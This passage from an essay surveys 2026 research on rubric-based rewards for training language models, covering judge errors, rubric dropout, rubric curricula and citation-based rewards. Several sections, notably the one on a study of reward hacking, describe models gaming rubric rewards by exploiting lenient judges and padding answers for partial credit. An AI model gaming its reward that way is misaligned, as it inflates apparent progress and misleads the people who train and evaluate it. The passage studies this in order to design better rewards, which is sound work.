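| Identifies the most likely explanation | Restates the question |
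| Draws only conclusions that the evidence supports | Restates the question |

To grade the last two criteria, the judge has to interpret the result itself, which is the task the rubric was supposed to make easier. If all six criteria have equal weight, an answer can meet the other four and earn 0.67 whatever it concludes.

The author could replace "identifies the most likely explanation" with "says that the unused half contained mislabelled examples". A judge could easily grade the new criterion, but the author would have to know that the explanation was true, as in a puzzle with a fixed set of possible explanations. If the author only believes it, the criterion rewards agreement with the author.

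The gradable criteria are still worth having because they can reward good practice in interpreting results, even when they can't reward the right interpretation. For example, a criterion about variation between runs would directly reward repeating experiments, which Fable 5.1 rarely did in TasteVal.

Developers can also take the criteria from experts' explanations of their own grades. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) did this at the investment company Vanguard to train a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained each grade. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria for a model judge and checked its scores against the experts' grades before training. For the reward, they combined the judge's scores with a program's measure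 of whether the search found the answer. This measure ties the reward partly to fact, but there is no equivalent for a result that nobody can explain yet. Experts who disagree about such a result would also give different explanations, which would lead to different rubrics.

### Combining judged and checkable criteria

A rubric can include criteria that a program checks. A similarly titled workshop study, *Rubric as Reward*, tried this on logic puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. A program could check the final answer, the format and, using the logic solver Z3, the validity of each step. Two other criteria needed judgement: whether the answer used the premises well and whether the reasoning was complete.

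The most accurate model was trained on the checkable criteria, scored separately. It solved 51.8% of 166 hard puzzles, 6.6 points more than the baseline. The difference is about 11 puzzles, so some of it could be chance. The study also found that training raised scores on the checkable criteria but lowered them on the judged ones, an effect it calls an "optimization tax". The judged criteria matter most in a rubric for an unexpected result.

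Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of reward on a much larger scale in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their dataset, Dr. SCI, has 1,006,701 science questions. About 461,000 are checkable by rule, meaning that the reference answer is something a program can verify exactly, such as a number, a formula or a multiple-choice letter. The other 545,000 or so are open-ended.

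The open-ended questions also have reference answers, so the split doesn't measure how much of science resists automatic checking. For example, the science questions of Gunjal and colleagues, one of the sources for Dr. SCI, include one about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Chemists know that it is ethanol, but a program can't reliably match a sentence that explains why. The proportions also depend on filtering, because Chen and colleagues removed open-ended mathematics questions and another 413,000 questions that a Qwen model solved in all eight attempts.

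OpenAI's o3 wrote a rubric for each open-ended question, with 14.5 criteria on average. Chen and colleagues added a separate check of the final answer and gave that check a dominant weight, because adding up criteria had encouraged long answers that collected partial credit. They compared this reward with others, starting from the same model each time. GPQA-General is their version of GPQA-Diamond without the answer options.

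| Reward | Training questions | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Judge's verdict of right or wrong | 100,000 open-ended | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Rubric alone | 100,000 open-ended | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Rubric and final answer | 100,000 open-ended | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Rule-based check | 100,000 checkable | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Both kinds of reward | 100,000 checkable and 53,000 open-ended | 54.2 | 24.9 |

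Training on a judge's verdict alone made the model worse than no training, which Chen and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The result may not hold for stronger judges, because their judge for open-ended questions was Qwen3-4B, which is no larger than the model they were training.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei train models to answer questions about images. For each criterion in a rubric, they decide whether to use a program or a model judge. If a criterion requires a particular time, for example, a language model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The researchers hide the correct time from the language model so that the model can't copy it. The same model judges the criteria that no program can check.

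Their system is also stricter about essential criteria. If an answer clearly fails even one, its whole reward is 0. Under this rule, the answer that recommended 780 mEq of bicarbonate would earn nothing.

Off-the-shelf models of moderate size often struggled with the detailed grading instructions, so Yu and colleagues trained a language model to serve as the reward model. Several leading models graded sample answers, and the median grade for each criterion became the answer key. The new model was rewarded for matching this key, so its grading could be checked automatically during training. It graded 95.0% of criteria correctly on a held-out test. If its errors were independent, it would grade every criterion in a seven-item rubric correctly about 70% of the time.

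The leading models supplied the grades for its training and validation data, so the 95.0% seems to measure agreement with those models rather than with people. Human judgement enters only through what the models had learned from people. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, models trained with the full system scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained with ordinary RLVR. This is a modest gain on tasks that a program can already partly check.

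### The judge's errors and the rubric's gaps

A model can game a rubric reward in two ways. It can exploit a judge that marks unmet criteria as met, or it can meet every criterion and neglect whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work at Scale AI, where some of them also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

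They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but gave no rewards. To find the training judge's errors, they compared its decisions with the panel's on the same rubric. To find gaps in the rubric, they had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

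The researchers measured the judge's errors by the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to accept and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

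By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the model's apparent progress was false. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly accepted only 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, so a test on fixed answers would have badly underestimated the problem.

Both judges made the same three kinds of error, in similar proportions. In 36% of errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic instead of the specific claim.

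A better judge greatly reduced these errors but didn't close the gaps in the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by 1.07 points for completeness but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

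Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In the rubrics they examined, such criteria had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but would find it very hard to list every way the answer could go wrong. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers say this evidence is only correlational.

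No people judged which answers were better overall, so the panel's preference without the rubric could partly reflect a bias toward short answers. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain by such a bias. The panel also agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as human graders usually agree with one another. However, the researchers trained only one model in each set-up, so the exact figures could change if they repeated the training.

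These findings matter especially for interpretation. An explanation of a surprising result can mention chance, bugs and rival theories and still draw the wrong conclusion. A rubric that gives credit for each possibility mentioned would favour the longest list.

### Rubric dropout

Scale AI's *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for the exploitation of fixed criteria, which is to ignore a random selection of them at each training step. Scale Labs (2026), the company's research site, announced the method in September as a "one-line fix". If the bicarbonate rubric lost a random half of its criteria at each step, a trick that satisfied one criterion would earn a reward only about half the time. All the answers to a question in the same step are graded on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another.

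The researchers trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the Qwen models' answers to separate test questions. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest of these models, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
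| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the later scores by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, for a smaller model. Scores still fell after their peak. In science, they had fallen 21.5 points by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 with it, so dropout prevented only about a quarter of the fall. Each setting had only one run, but the benefit appeared in both subjects and at most model sizes.

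Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found that it improved the scores further.

Stopping at the right moment would have helped more than dropout. In science, the model trained without dropout scored 67.5 at its best, above the later average of 57.4 with dropout. But the training judge's scores kept rising, so finding the stopping point required the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. In all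 four of their main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

Dropout also can't add missing criteria. It only changes how often each existing criterion counts, so a rubric that barely covers false claims will still barely cover them. *Chasing the Tail* argues that rewards fail mainly by not distinguishing excellent answers from merely great ones, and reports that writing criteria by comparing strong, varied answers substantially reduces the problem.

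In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add criteria during training instead of dropping them. They trained a model to write short fiction, starting with one criterion and adding another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always had half the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model judged the stories by comparing them in pairs. With a fixed rubric, the reward rose steadily but the stories did not consistently improve. With the growing rubric, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

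This is stronger evidence than another model's scores because people did the judging. It may not carry over to science, though, because an explanation can please every reader and still be false, whereas pleasing readers is a large part of fiction's purpose.

### Predicting citations

Readers' approval can supply the reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, which uses citations as the measure of approval. The researchers collect pairs of papers and record which paper in each pair has more citations relative to comparable work. They train a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which paper that is from the titles and abstracts. Its predictions serve as the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas.

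The human judgement here comes from thousands of researchers who decided what to cite. Their decisions took years, but Scientific Judge can score a new idea immediately. That score is a prediction about a paper nobody has written, while the citation counts are facts.

This can reward popularity, since a fashionable topic or a famous author also attracts citations. But popularity isn't independent of quality, because researchers have some reason to avoid building on work they think is bad. These invented figures show how both can be true.

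| Idea | Chance of many citations |
|---|---|
| Sound, on a fashionable topic | 40% |
| Flawed, on a fashionable topic | 25% |
| Sound, on an unfashionable topic | 10% |
| Flawed, on an unfashionable topic | 5% |

On either topic, the sound idea gets more citations than the flawed one, so citations carry some information about quality. But the flawed idea on the fashionable topic gets more citations than the sound idea on the unfashionable topic. A model trained on this reward could raise it by having better ideas or by switching to a fashionable topic, and switching is usually easier. Training the judge only on comparisons between papers on the same topic would reduce this bias, but the judge could still give higher scores to fashionable methods or confident abstracts.

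The NeurIPS reanalysis gives the reply limited support. It found a link between reviewers' scores and later citations only among rejected papers. If reviewers' scores reflect quality at all, citations may help to separate weak work from decent work but not to identify the best. A model that already proposes decent ideas would then learn little from the reward except which research is fashionable.

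The method has a more basic limitation for interpreting results, because a judge that reads only the title and abstract sees the authors' own interpretation and can't discover that a bug produced the result. Joseph Weber's mistaken claim about gravitational waves attracted plenty of attention, and it was arguably useful because it got other physicists to look. Predicted citations could therefore be a reasonable reward for choosing questions that other researchers will want to pursue, but they are a poor reward for interpreting the results.
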